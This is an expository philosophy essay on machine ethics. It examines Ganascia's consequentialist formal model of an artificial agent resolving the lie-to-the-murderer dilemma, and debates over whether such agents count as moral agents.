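# What it means for an artificial agent to be moral: a consequentialist account built on values attached to outcomes

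## The question and the proposed answer

Machine ethics is the study of how computer programs and robots ought to behave and how to build them so that they do. In one of its examples, which is centuries old, a murderer asks you where your friend is hiding. You can tell the truth, in which case the murderer will probably find your friend, or you can lie.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist in Paris, has used this example since about 2006 to work out what it would mean for an artificial agent to be moral. In this literature, an artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do based on its goals. Suppose such a program has two rules, "do not lie" and "do not let people die". On most days it can obey both. When the murderer asks his question it cannot, because telling the truth leads to a death and the only alternative is to lie. If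 the programmer wrote the rules as plain logic, without exceptions, the program can then derive both that it must lie and that it must not. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the program cannot use its rules to choose what to do, and adding two more rules of the same kind would not help.

An ethical dilemma is a situation like this one, in which every available act breaks some moral rule that the agent accepts. Moral philosophers take two broad approaches to dilemmas. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their consequences, so a consequentialist considers only what would follow from lying and from telling the truth. Deontology is the view that morality requires some acts and forbids others for reasons at least partly independent of their consequences. A deontologist may still think that you should lie to the murderer, but not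 solely because lying leads to a better outcome.

Ganascia's proposal is consequentialist. The agent works out the consequences of each option and chooses the one whose worst consequence is least bad.

### Kant and Constant on the lie

The example became famous through a dispute between Immanuel Kant and the French politician and writer Benjamin Constant. In his 1796 pamphlet *Des réactions politiques*, Constant attacked a "German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to murderers who ask whether the friend they are chasing is hiding in your house. According to Allen Wood's introduction to an English edition of Kant's reply, a German translation of the pamphlet appeared the next year with a note by Karl Friedrich Cramer, who reported that Constant had told him the philosopher was Kant.

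Constant wanted to keep the duty to tell the truth but limit it. He thought that the duty, taken alone and without limits, would make society impossible, but that rejecting it would destroy the foundations of morality and make society collapse too. People needed an intermediate principle that showed how to apply the general one. He found it in the idea that a duty in one person always corresponds to a right in another. He concluded that you owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others, so you may lie to the murderer.

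Kant rejected this in his 1797 essay, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He restricted the question to cases where a person cannot avoid answering yes or no, and held that truthfulness in such cases is a duty owed to everyone, whatever harm follows. He thought the lie wrongs mankind in general, though not the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. The liar does what one person can to make people stop believing declarations, and rights under contracts depend on that belief. Kant allowed that Constant's intermediate principles may settle how a strict principle applies to actual cases, but held that they may never make exceptions to it, since a principle with exceptions is no longer universal.

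Kant also had an argument about blame. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend is not at home, and your friend has in fact slipped out without your knowing it. The murderer turns back, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thought that you would then share responsibility for the death, since whoever lies must answer for the consequences, however unforeseen. If you had told the truth and your friend had died, the death would have been an accident for which the law could not fault you. This assignment of blame is uneven, and few readers have found it persuasive. But the example raises a difficulty for anyone who judges acts by their outcomes, because the person at the scene may be wrong about what the outcome will be.

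Scholars disagree about how seriously to take the essay. In the introduction to his book *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* (2025), the philosopher Jens Timmermann collects some of the excuses that Kant's admirers have made for it, including H. J. Paton's suggestion that Kant wrote it "in a bad temper in his old age". Timmermann does not accept them, because Kant was just as strict about lying in his other late works. But in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, Timmermann (2025) calls the essay's argument from contracts "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750. He reads the essay as philosophy of law rather than ethics. He also explains that the householder cannot just keep quiet, because the murderer is threatening to kill him as well unless he says yes or no.

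Neither man was a consequentialist. Harm matters to Constant because it cancels the murderer's right to the truth, and he never weighs the badness of a lie against the badness of a death. Samuel Johnson, whom Timmermann quotes, gave an older and plainer answer that is closer to the predicament of the machine with two rules. He held that you may mislead the murderer because you already have an obligation not to betray a man to him. On this view, one of two obligations gives way to the other, but Johnson did not say how to tell, in general, which one.

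### Three ethical systems in one logic

Ganascia came to the example through a practical problem. In a short abstract, *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents*, he described a March 2006 conference session about "elves", programs that act as personal secretaries. One elf had telephoned its owner at three in the morning to report that his ten o'clock flight was late. Ganascia wanted agents to be more discreet, and he noticed that people make incompatible demands of them. We want a personal robot to protect its owner, keep its owner's secrets and tell the truth to anyone who asks. He suggested a "common sense ethic", a set of conflicting rules among which the most specific one applies. The abstract already included a version of the murderer's question, set in occupied France, where the Gestapo asks about the friend in your house.

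Ganascia (2007) then gave the full treatment in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, with a journal version the same year titled *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*. He wanted to write down several moral theories precisely enough for a computer to derive what each one recommends, so that people could compare them and see their hidden assumptions. He was not trying to show which theory is right.

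For this he needed a logic that tolerates exceptions. In ordinary logic, new information never invalidates a proved conclusion, but in a non-monotonic logic it can. For example, you might conclude that a bird flies, then withdraw that conclusion when you learn that the bird is a penguin. Answer set programming is a practical way to compute with such a logic. The programmer writes rules, and a solver returns every "answer set", which is roughly a minimal description of a world in which all the rules hold. If the rules leave a choice open, the solver returns several.

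Ganascia encoded three ethical systems in this way and gave each of them the murderer's question.

Ganascia took his first decision procedure from Aristotle, whom he read as advising people to consider all the actions open to them and choose the least unjust. An action counts as just if its worst consequence is no worse than the worst consequence of any alternative. The programmer has to list what each action leads to and rank the consequences by how bad they are. Ganascia specified that telling the truth leads to a murder, and that lying and murder are both bad. In half of the resulting answer sets the agent told the truth, and in the other half it lied.

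The tie arises because the program treats lying as worse than any other act unless it can show that lying is better. It treats murder the same way, so each comes out worse than the other. To break the tie, Ganascia added a line stating that a lie is better than a murder, which eliminated every answer set that included telling the truth. He acknowledged that nothing in the system justifies the extra line and that someone has to put it in.

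Ganascia's encoding of Kant's system has no ranking of better and worse. I may act on any maxim, or personal rule of conduct, that everyone could adopt. The program copies my maxim to every other person, marks as untrustworthy anyone whose maxim is to lie, and rejects any world in which nobody is left to trust. If I make lying my maxim, so does everyone else, and no acceptable world remains. I must therefore tell the truth even though it gets my friend killed. Ganascia pointed out that lying is still possible in this system, though I cannot accept a right to lie as a law for everyone. For example, if we add that Peter lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder, the only result is that I cannot trust Peter.

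It is unclear how much of Kant's verdict comes from his theory and how much from the way the program encodes it. The program uses a very crude notion of trust, in which a person who would lie in this one case is completely untrustworthy. Most of us would trust a neighbour who lies only to murderers. With a finer notion of trust, the same test might well permit the lie, so the program is weak evidence that universalisation alone rules out all lying.

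To represent Constant's view, Ganascia wrote a general principle that one should tell the truth, and a more specific principle that one should not tell it to someone who does not deserve it. A person does not deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling it is worse than lying. The solver returned only the lie. The encoding had to record who is listening as well as who is speaking, because for Constant what you owe depends on who asks, whereas Ganascia's Kant treats every statement as addressed to the public. Ganascia hoped the exercise would reveal hidden assumptions of this kind.

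Ganascia considered it significant that nobody had to specify in this program that a lie is better than a denunciation. I doubt that this is much of an advantage over the Aristotelian version, because the code still determines who deserves the truth by checking whether the murder is worse than the lie.

The values seem to carry over from the Aristotelian program. If they do, murder and lying are still each worse than the other, and the tie disappears only because Constant's rule checks the comparison in one direction. The encoding is also more consequentialist than Constant's own text, which says that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others and doesn't compare that truth with the lie.

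### The agent of 2012

Ganascia's later work dropped the label "Aristotelian" but kept the test of the worst consequence. He built the test into a model of an agent in *An Agent-Based Formalization for Resolving Ethical Conflicts*, published in workshop notes edited by Konieczny and Meyer (2012). The paper criticizes standard deontic logic, the basic formal logic of obligation, in which two obligations can never conflict and dilemmas are therefore impossible. Other logicians had already tried to fix this by ranking norms or allowing exceptions to them. Ganascia objected that their agents merely respect norms, as if morality involved nothing more, when an agent should sometimes break a norm because keeping it would have worse consequences. He presented his model as an attempt to clarify what it means for an artificial cognitive agent to be moral. His short answer is that such an agent has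 conflicting intentions and chooses among them itself.

The model is a belief-desire-intention agent, a common design in artificial intelligence. Its beliefs are what the program takes to be true of its situation, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are what it plans to do. It forms intentions by applying rules to its beliefs and desires.

1. It forms intentions. Someone has asked a question and the agent wants to answer, so its rules produce both an intention to lie and an intention to tell the truth.
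2. It adds consequences. Among its beliefs is the statement that not lying leads to a murder.
3. It finds the consistent options, the largest sets of intentions and consequences that contain no contradiction. There are two: lie, or tell the truth and have someone murdered.
4. It ranks the options by the worst thing in each, using the values that its designers gave it.
5. It chooses the option whose worst element is least bad. If its values place murder below lying, it lies.

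As in 2007, the verdict depends on someone's having told the agent that murder is worse than lying.

In a 2015 chapter for a book on ethical systems for robots, Ganascia restated the account to set out what an ethical robot requires. He argued that ethical reasoning must tolerate exceptions and, at least for a consequentialist, consider the known consequences of actions. He offered answer set programming and the belief-desire-intention agent as two ways to implement such reasoning.

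He has since written about lying again, with two colleagues. *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) uses a case much like Kant's story of the friend who slips out, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre's *The Wall*, which is set in the Spanish Civil War. Falangists demand to know where Pablo's comrade Ramon is. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and keeps Ramon safe. Under more pressure, he says that Ramon is in the cemetery. He believes this is false too, but Ramon is there and the Falangists kill him.

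The program forbids both lies under a strict deontological theory. Under a theory like Constant's, it permits both because the Falangists do not deserve the truth. A second version of that theory also requires the lie to turn out better than honesty, and under it the program permits only the first lie. Under a consequentialist theory that adds up everything that actually follows from the two lies together, the program forbids both. If it instead judges each lie separately by its expected results, it permits the lie about Madrid and forbids the one about the cemetery. The cemetery verdict is hard to reconcile with the use of expected results, since Pablo had every reason to think that the Falangists would find the cemetery empty.

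## When an artificial agent counts as a moral agent

A moral agent is an agent whose choices we can assess as right or wrong, but philosophers disagree about what that requires. For Ganascia, a moral agent has conflicting intentions and chooses among them itself. In his 2012 paper for Konieczny and Meyer, he argued that an agent can act ethically only if it can choose between different intentions. A wholly predetermined agent never deliberates, so it cannot be moral, and moral agents must therefore be autonomous.

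Philosophers in Kant's tradition call agents autonomous if they make their own laws. Ganascia saw that no program is autonomous in this sense, because people write its rules, so he settled for a weaker notion he called restricted autonomy. A machine has restricted autonomy if no human controls it in real time and it chooses its own intentions in light of its surroundings and goals. A remote-controlled drone doesn't qualify, but a household robot that works out its own answer to a caller at the door does, even though a programmer wrote every rule it uses.

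Ganascia must mean something narrow by "predetermined". His own agent is a program whose beliefs, desires and values determine which options it may choose, and it would fail his test if that made it predetermined. He remarks that designers give simple automata their intentions directly, which suggests that an agent is predetermined when its designers set its intentions this way.

Suppose two robots both lie to the murderer. The first has a single instruction, to tell every caller that nobody is home. The second derives two intentions, to lie and to tell the truth, and picks the lie because it has the information that the truth leads to a murder. When the postman calls, the first robot lies again and the second tells the truth. On this reading, moral agency depends on whether the program compares alternatives, which a deterministic program can do.

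The criterion is still too broad. A standard chess program considers many moves that it cannot play together and picks the one whose worst outcome, given the opponent's best replies, is least bad. Nobody controls it in real time, yet it is not a moral agent. The main difference between it and the robot at the door is that the robot's values rank lies and murders instead of positions on a board. Ganascia's examples make this difference less clear, because he applies the same method to a dinner guest who must either eat crab with his fingers or offend his host, a conflict he grants is a matter of convention and not really a moral one.

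Read literally, the criterion also excludes anyone whose intentions have never conflicted, though such a person is surely still a moral agent. It makes more sense to require the ability to choose among conflicting intentions, whether or not a conflict has come up.

### Behaviour, intentions and the robot soldier

A simpler definition counts an agent as ethical if its behaviour is morally acceptable. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon (2019) adopts a version of it in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*. His "weakly ethical" agent behaves in ways people would consider ethical in a human. It does no ethical reasoning of its own, because the ethical theory belongs to its designers. A designer who favours deontology, for example, chooses some rules and builds an agent that follows them. The agent did not discover the rules and does not follow them out of respect for morality. Bench-Capon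 chose this notion to set aside questions about mental states and motives. He thinks we need well-behaved machines now, and that "strongly ethical" agents may be a long way off.

Ganascia rejected defining a moral agent as one that behaves acceptably. He wrote that this definition leads to philosophical "strangenesses and incongruities", which he declined to describe. He insisted only on distinguishing the rules an agent's behaviour conforms to from the rules that actually govern the machine.

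Defining moral agency by good behaviour confuses being a moral agent with being a good one. A garden gate never lies or steals, so it conforms to the rules against both, but no moral rule plays any part in how it works. A man who thinks hard about whether to betray his friend, and then does, has behaved unacceptably but is still a moral agent. If he were not, we could not blame him. This confusion is less of a problem for Bench-Capon, who mainly wants some assurance that machines will not do harm. Someone buying a care robot might reasonably want the same thing.

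Ganascia divided an agent's operation into three levels and thought that morality directly concerns the middle one, where the agent forms its intentions. The lowest level contains its desires and beliefs, which come from its designers, its sensors and the programs that interpret the sensors' signals. At the top level, the agent plans and carries out its actions. A machine that carries out a good intention badly lacks knowledge or rationality. It may do damage, but it is not really in conflict with its surroundings. A machine whose intentions conflict with human interests is more troubling, and better sensors or motors would not fix the problem.

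Ganascia briefly considered a robot soldier. Just war theory includes a principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and a principle of proportionality, which forbids harm to civilians that is excessive relative to the military gain. A robot that mistakes unarmed civilians for fighters could violate both, with catastrophic effects. Ganascia accepted this, but he attributed the mistake to the sensors and pattern recognition, whose reliability he treated as outside the scope of his paper.

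Suppose the robot's rules require it to shoot fighters and spare civilians, but it mistakes three farmers carrying rakes for fighters carrying rifles and kills them. It intended to shoot fighters. Locating the fault outside that intention is partly right, because we judge a human soldier who makes an honest mistake very differently from one who sets out to kill farmers.

But we also ask the human soldier how sure he was. If he could not see clearly, he should have waited, and he could have intended to wait. Choosing whether to fire or wait when the identification is doubtful is therefore a choice between intentions, at the level where Ganascia locates morality. Ganascia's agent cannot make this choice as it stands, because a belief in his logic is either in the agent's store or not, and the agent cannot represent the men as probably fighters.

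Designers could work around this by giving the robot a belief that the identification is doubtful, a statement that firing when in doubt leads to civilian deaths, and an intention to hold fire. The model would then handle the case quite well, but somebody would still have to decide how much doubt the robot's perception should report. That decision about the lowest level has as much moral weight as the choice of values.

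Ganascia's division works for the occasional error but not for a general inability to recognize morally relevant facts, as in a robot that regularly confused civilians with fighters. The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma counts the ability to identify the facts that make a moral rule relevant as part of knowing right from wrong. Someone who knows that killing is wrong must also see that the rule applies to firing a loaded gun at a person's head. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, similarly requires that a moral agent be able to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. On either view, a robot that cannot tell civilians from fighters lacks part of what makes an agent moral, however good its intentions are.

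### The robot at the door under other criteria

Other writers use different criteria for moral agency, which can be compared using the robot that lies to the murderer and tells the postman the truth. Its designers gave it fixed rules and a fixed ranking, it does not learn, and it presumably feels nothing. It counts as a moral agent under Ganascia's criterion, and as a weakly ethical one under Bench-Capon's, assuming that we would approve of a person who told the same lie.

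Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* describes the four kinds of ethical agent distinguished by the philosopher James Moor. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a lock that keeps a murderer out. An implicit ethical agent responds automatically in ways that suit certain situations, like a robot that tells every caller nobody is home. An explicit ethical agent has general principles that it adjusts or interprets to fit different situations. A full ethical agent also makes ethical judgements about a wide variety of situations and can often justify them. Moor's model of a full ethical agent was an ordinary adult human, to whom we usually attribute consciousness and free will.

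Ganascia's robot is an explicit ethical agent, though not a full one. A Robohub post about a robot with consequentialist ethics describes explicit agents simply as machines that can reason about ethics, and Ganascia's robot does so within narrow limits. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. This seems right, because if we keep adding exceptions to the crude robot's single instruction, its answers will eventually match those of the robot that compares alternatives.

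Some philosophers think that only the last of Moor's kinds should be called an ethical agent. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all, and that Moor was wrong to dismiss this view. If this is right, the robot is not literally an explicit ethical agent, because it does not act in the sense that agency requires. Moor's scheme remains in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether it can still help regulators now that the European Union has its AI Act.

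In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders took nearly the opposite approach. They called a system an agent if it is interactive (it and its environment act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (its experience can change the rules by which it changes state). They counted such an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They also held that whether a system qualifies depends on which of its features an observer considers.

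The robot at the door is interactive, and we can suppose that it is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but it fails the test of adaptability because its rules never change. An email filter that learns from its user's corrections could count as a moral agent, provided that deleting the wrong message can seriously harm somebody. These results are odd, because the robot weighs a rule about lying against a death, while the filter has no moral rules. Semler puts Floridi and Sanders among the writers who make room for artificial moral agents by revising the concept, and the filter example shows that the revision is large.

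Himma's criterion is closer to ordinary usage. He thinks moral agency requires the capacity to choose one's acts freely and to know right from wrong. To choose freely, an agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. A person does not meet this condition if someone else has injected them with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage. To know right from wrong, an agent must have some understanding of concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic moral principles, and be able to see when a rule is relevant and apply it to clear cases.

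Ganascia's robot arguably passes the test of direct causation, since nobody steers it while it answers the door. It does less well on knowledge, because it can apply its rule about lying but its understanding of "wrong" consists of a few statements that one thing is worse than another. Himma also thinks each of these capacities requires consciousness, so he would exclude the robot however many rules its designers added.

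### Must a moral agent be conscious?

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a fuller argument for excluding machines that feel nothing. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" to mean an imaginary exact physical copy of a conscious person that has no experiences. Véliz compares algorithms to zombies because they may do some of what moral agents do but feel nothing. She holds that understanding what it means to inflict pain on someone requires having felt pain. An algorithm, she argues, can at most have values as "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. She concludes that something that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

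That nearly describes Ganascia's agent. Its values are a list of comparisons, such as "murder is worse than lying", and nothing else in it could count as caring about murder.

Semler argues that a moral agent does not need feeling, or phenomenal consciousness, which an agent has when there is something it is like to be in its states. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means only that information is available to it for uses such as memory and reasoning. Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Semler then examines four capacities that such an agent needs and asks whether any of them requires phenomenal consciousness.

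An agent must be able to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. You can believe that Switzerland is a country and pack your passport because of it, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without the belief or desire feeling like anything.

An agent also needs moral concepts. A being that has never felt pain lacks one part of the concept of pain, but it can still know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. He attributes to Raffaele Rodogno the opposing view that nobody fully grasps "morally wrong" without moral emotions, much as a blind person with a device for reading light frequencies would miss how colours affect our moods. Semler replies that this standard is too strict. The blind person can learn that blue calms people, and it would be strange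 to say that she has no concept of blue.

An agent must also respond to moral reasons, by noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as counting for or against an act, and changing its decision when the reasons change. This does not seem to require feelings. We often feel moved by reasons, but we sometimes decide against the stronger feeling. And if we learned that someone had made a long series of sensible moral decisions without any feelings influencing them, we would not call her unresponsive to reasons.

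Moral understanding is the hardest of Semler's four capacities. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, Semler takes it to include the ability to follow and give explanations of why something is wrong and to reach the right conclusion in similar cases. These abilities don't obviously require feeling. For example, we understand that making an octopus suffer is wrong even though we don't know what its suffering is like.

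Véliz has an answer to examples of this kind. She claims only that you need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, not that you must have felt every sort of pain, and every human who worries about octopuses has that sense. Semler concedes that the examples involve conscious people and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. Véliz's side still needs to explain why the bare knowledge that pain is bad isn't enough, and why a little experience of pain would help someone understand wrongs that have nothing to do with pain. This demand seems fair, but it falls well short of showing that unfeeling moral agents are possible.

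Véliz also thinks that feeling makes us care. Imagining the pain that an act would cause moves us not to do it. Semler replies that an unfeeling agent could still desire that others be well off, and might even have more desires about others than about itself, since satisfying selfish desires would give it no pleasure. The two disagree about whether a state that feels like nothing can amount to caring.

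Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (University of Leeds, 2023), offers a different argument against the consciousness requirement. Gudmunsen argues that people are good at telling who is a moral agent although they do not know who is conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. One could reply that we reasonably take other humans to be conscious, or that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. Gudmunsen answers the first reply by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much more doubtful. I don't think this answers the second, because if we cannot tell whether a robot is conscious, we may also be unable to tell whether it is a moral agent.

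Even if Semler is right, the robot at the door is not a moral agent, because it falls short in ways unrelated to feeling. Semler suggests that an agent with moral concepts must be able to tell a moral rule from a convention, but Ganascia's program treats the murder and the crab dinner the same way. In the simplest form of the program, "someone is murdered" is a single symbol that the program cannot break into parts. If the caller at the door wants to blind the friend instead of killing him, the robot has no symbol for that and cannot reason from one case to the other. On Semler's argument, a future machine could still be a moral agent, but Semler says that such a machine is a long way off.

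### Does it act for moral reasons?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that robots cannot make moral judgements. Their argument, as Gudmunsen and Semler report it, starts from the claim that nobody can write morality down as a set of universal, easily applied rules. An agent therefore needs judgement, not just rules, to respond properly to moral reasons. A computer can only follow rules or behave arbitrarily, so it cannot respond this way. Semler observes that if this is the problem, it lies in how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

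Gudmunsen grants for the sake of argument that nobody can codify morality, and tries to show that a machine could respond to moral reasons anyway. The example is an imaginary Moral Decision Machine, whose builders assemble an enormous database of moral decisions that humans made over several centuries, with a detailed record of the circumstances of each one. In a new situation, the machine gathers the facts, finds a past situation that matches in all relevant respects, and does what the human did. If it is in charge of a hostage negotiation, it finds a negotiator who faced a similar hostage-taker in a similar building and copies that person's actions. If the situation changes, it searches again.

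Gudmunsen admits that such a machine might be erratic. It could copy a cautious negotiator for an hour and then switch to one who wants to storm the building. It would also copy occasional mistakes. But humans make mistakes too, and Gudmunsen thinks the machine would respond to moral reasons about as well as the people in its database, even though nobody had given it a moral principle.

It is less clear that the machine would act *for* those reasons. Gudmunsen accepts that it might not be able to identify or understand them. It stores the negotiator's words because he said them, and nothing in it represents the hostage's life as a reason for choosing them carefully. Semler requires a moral agent to treat a moral consideration as a reason, and the machine does not seem to do this.

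Ganascia's robot does somewhat better on this point. The murder appears among the consequences of telling the truth and is the reason not to tell it. If we delete the statement that the truth leads to a murder, the robot stops lying, so to that extent its behaviour depends on the right consideration in the right way.

But the robot is also the kind of machine that Purves and his colleagues had in mind, since everything it does follows from a short list of rules and rankings. Gudmunsen's reply does not help the robot, because the Moral Decision Machine escapes the objection by doing without moral rules. Adding exceptions to the robot's rules would help only up to a point. Bench-Capon remarks that foreseeing every exception to a rule is as impossible as foreseeing every consequence of an act. If moral judgement goes beyond rules, the robot acts for moral reasons only in cases that its designers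 thought of.

Gudmunsen does not conclude that the Moral Decision Machine is a moral agent. The reason is that it relies entirely on moral deference, which means taking someone else's word as settling a moral question. In Hills's example, Eleanor, who enjoys meat, realises that eating it raises moral issues, asks a reliable friend, and accepts without further thought that it is wrong. Many philosophers think there is a problem with deferring in this way, although there would be nothing odd about her taking a friend's word for the time of a train.

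They disagree about what has gone wrong. Eleanor may not understand why eating meat is wrong, and so may not see what follows for chicken. She may struggle to know whom to trust on moral matters. Or her new belief may not express her own character and values. Gudmunsen thinks only this last explanation counts against the machine, because its conduct never expresses values of its own. It therefore isn't autonomous, and an agent that isn't autonomous can't be responsible. The same may be true of many real systems, including those trained with human feedback on their behaviour.

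### Is the choice really the designers'?

The same worry applies to Ganascia's robot, whose designers ranked murder as worse than lying. If they had ranked lying as worse, the robot would have told the murderer the truth. The designers seem to have made the moral choice that the robot carried out.

Gudmunsen separates two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a vehicle autonomous if it operates without anyone's direct control, whereas philosophers call an agent autonomous if it governs itself. Restricted autonomy is close to the engineers' notion, except that the machine also selects its own intentions. Nobody thinks that autonomy in the engineers' sense is enough to make a self-driving car blameworthy for a crash.

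The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that even a robot with all the abilities of a moral agent would not be one, because engineering an agent's character is too much like manipulating a person. If a neuroscientist secretly changed your values overnight, most of us would not hold you responsible for acting on the new ones. A programmer does something similar by setting a robot's values before it first acts.

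The usual reply is that humans don't choose the genes, parents and schooling that give them their character either. If this kind of history prevents robots from being moral agents, it seems to prevent us as well. Several leading philosophers of responsibility would agree that a designed agent can be responsible, though they were writing about people. In a thought experiment by Alfred Mele, Diana designs a zygote so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a particular act years later. John Martin Fischer thinks Ernie can be responsible for the act because the reasoning that leads to it is his own, but that an adult who has been secretly manipulated is not responsible. Harry Frankfurt thinks that in both cases responsibility depends on the sort of person one is now, and that history is irrelevant.

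Gudmunsen tries to distinguish Ernie from the rest of us using Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of a causal source. The causal source of an act is, roughly, the earlier factor that most reliably makes the difference to whether the act happens across a range of circumstances. When you decide to go home and do so, your decision is normally the source, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. On Gudmunsen's condition, you are not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of your doing it. Ernie fails this condition because the source of his act is Diana's action. Most people pass, since after an ordinary upbringing they are themselves the source of many of their acts. Most designed machines fail, but a machine might pass if its values came from an evolutionary process and no designer's action was their source.

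On Gudmunsen's account, only other agents can take away an agent's autonomy. Gudmunsen supports this with a borrowed case in which a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The driver is responsible even if the pothole was the most reliable cause of the crash, so potholes do not take away autonomy. Gudmunsen also holds that the other agent need not intend the result. But suppose a workman dug the hole without thinking about traffic. An agent's action is now the causal source of the crash, so by Gudmunsen's condition the driver is not responsible. That cannot be right, because he was just as distracted as before.

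So it is hard to show that being designed rules out moral agency as such. However, the reply that humans are no different works only if the robot now has what responsible humans have, and Ganascia's robot plainly lacks the ability to question the ranking it uses. A child whose parents taught her never to lie can grow up, think about the murderer at the door and decide that her parents were wrong. The objection about designers is strongest against machines that cannot revise their values, wherever those values came from.

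### Can it be responsible?

Himma thinks accountability is central to what "moral agent" means, because to be subject to moral standards is to be answerable for one's behaviour under them. He also thinks it makes sense to praise or punish only a being that can feel states such as pride and shame, so reproaching the robot at the door would be pointless.

Semler agrees that there is no point in praising a machine that cannot be happy if the aim is to make it happy. But a being can deserve praise even when praising it does no good. Suppose a zombie harms someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no clear reason why not feeling the victim's pain would keep the zombie from being responsible, but admits that philosophers who base responsibility on emotions such as resentment and guilt will not be convinced.

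Ganascia's robot cannot recognise afterwards that it chose badly, or make amends. Much more capable systems may also fail to meet these conditions. The essay *Are current AIs moral agents?* rejects Véliz's argument from sentience but still concludes that current AI systems are not moral agents, because they cannot bear responsibility on any of three major accounts of responsibility. So one can agree with Semler about consciousness and still deny that today's machines are moral agents.

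If the robot's lie gets the friend killed, as in Kant's story of the friend who slips out, and the robot is not responsible, we will look to its designers, who may say that they could not have foreseen the death. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and nobody is to blame. Calling the robot a moral agent in Ganascia's sense does not close the gap, because his criterion requires only that the robot choose, not that it be responsible for the choice.

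One could reply that moral agency does not require responsibility. Floridi and Sanders held that a machine can be the source of a wrong, and that we can correct it or switch it off for that reason, without its being to blame. We can also say that a robot chose wrongly, and mean more than that it malfunctioned, without being angry with it. Whether this is enough for moral agency depends partly on how we define the term. Himma, Semler and Gudmunsen all include responsibility in the concept, as do most of us when we talk about people.

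If they are right, Ganascia has described a moral choice. An agent finds its rules in conflict, considers the consequences of each course, and breaks one rule because keeping it would be worse. The description fits a frightened householder as well as a program, and we can use it to see exactly which belief or value decided the choice. Ganascia claimed in his abstract that his formalization deals with dilemmas in a way that "mimics" our moral consciousness, but a program could mimic it without being a moral agent.

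## From desires and beliefs to consistent options

Ganascia's agent first works out which courses of action are open to it, then uses its values to pick one. His 2012 paper for Konieczny and Meyer defines both stages formally. The first stage matters as much as the second because the agent can choose only from the options it has found. As printed, the paper's definitions do not always produce the options listed in its examples.

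### Rules, beliefs and consequences

The agent's language consists of simple statements such as "lie" or "someone asks a question". The sign ¬ means "not". Ganascia assumes that anyone who answers either lies or tells the truth, so ¬lie stands for telling the truth.

A behaviour rule has the form "desire | belief ⇒ intention". The agent keeps one store of current desires and another of the facts it perceives. A rule fires when the first store contains everything to the left of the bar and the second contains everything between the bar and the arrow. The agent then forms the intention on the right. Two rules cover the murderer's question:

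- {answer} | {someone asks a question} ⇒ lie
- {answer} | {someone asks a question} ⇒ ¬lie

Both rules fire if the agent wants to answer and perceives that someone has asked, and neither fires if it has no wish to answer. The belief part of a rule can also be empty, in which case the rule fires whenever the agent has the desire.

Neither store may contain negative statements, nor may the conditions of a behaviour rule. A designer therefore cannot write "answer truthfully unless the caller is armed" as a single rule. New facts can make more rules fire but can never stop one from firing, so the agent can only handle exceptions later, when it discards some of its intentions. Ganascia also assumes that the agent's desires are consistent with one another and leaves conflicts among them to other work on agents.

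The agent's beliefs have three parts, which Ganascia writes as ⟨σ, V, C⟩. σ is the store of perceived facts. V is the value order, a list of comparisons such as "murder ≻ lie", where ≻ means "is worse than". The order is partial, so the designers may leave some pairs uncompared. C is a list of consequential rules, such as {¬lie} → murder, where → means "leads to". The double arrow in a behaviour rule instead shows what the agent comes to intend.

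Definition 1 in the paper settles what counts as a consequence. A statement is a consequence of a set of acts if it meets any of these conditions:

- it is already in the set;
- a consequential rule leads to it from statements in the set;
- it follows once you have added some other consequence to the set.

The last condition lets the agent chain rules together. If telling the truth leads to the murderer learning where your friend is, and this leads to a murder, then the murder is a consequence of telling the truth. The first condition makes every act one of its own consequences. No rule in the example starts from the lie, so without this condition the lie would have no consequences, and the agent could not compare its badness with that of a murder.

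### From the conflict set to the options

The conflict set contains every intention that the fired rules produce. For the murderer's question, it is {lie, ¬lie}. The agent cannot carry out both, so it looks for parts of the set that it can carry out. It needs a test for contradictions to find them.

Definition 4 gives a test for whether a set of intentions α is consistent. The agent intends a statement φ if φ is among the consequences of some member of α. It intends two statements together if α leads to each of them. The set is contradictory if α leads to both a statement and its negation. On this definition, an agent that intends to tell the truth also intends the murder, though many philosophers would say that it only foresees it.

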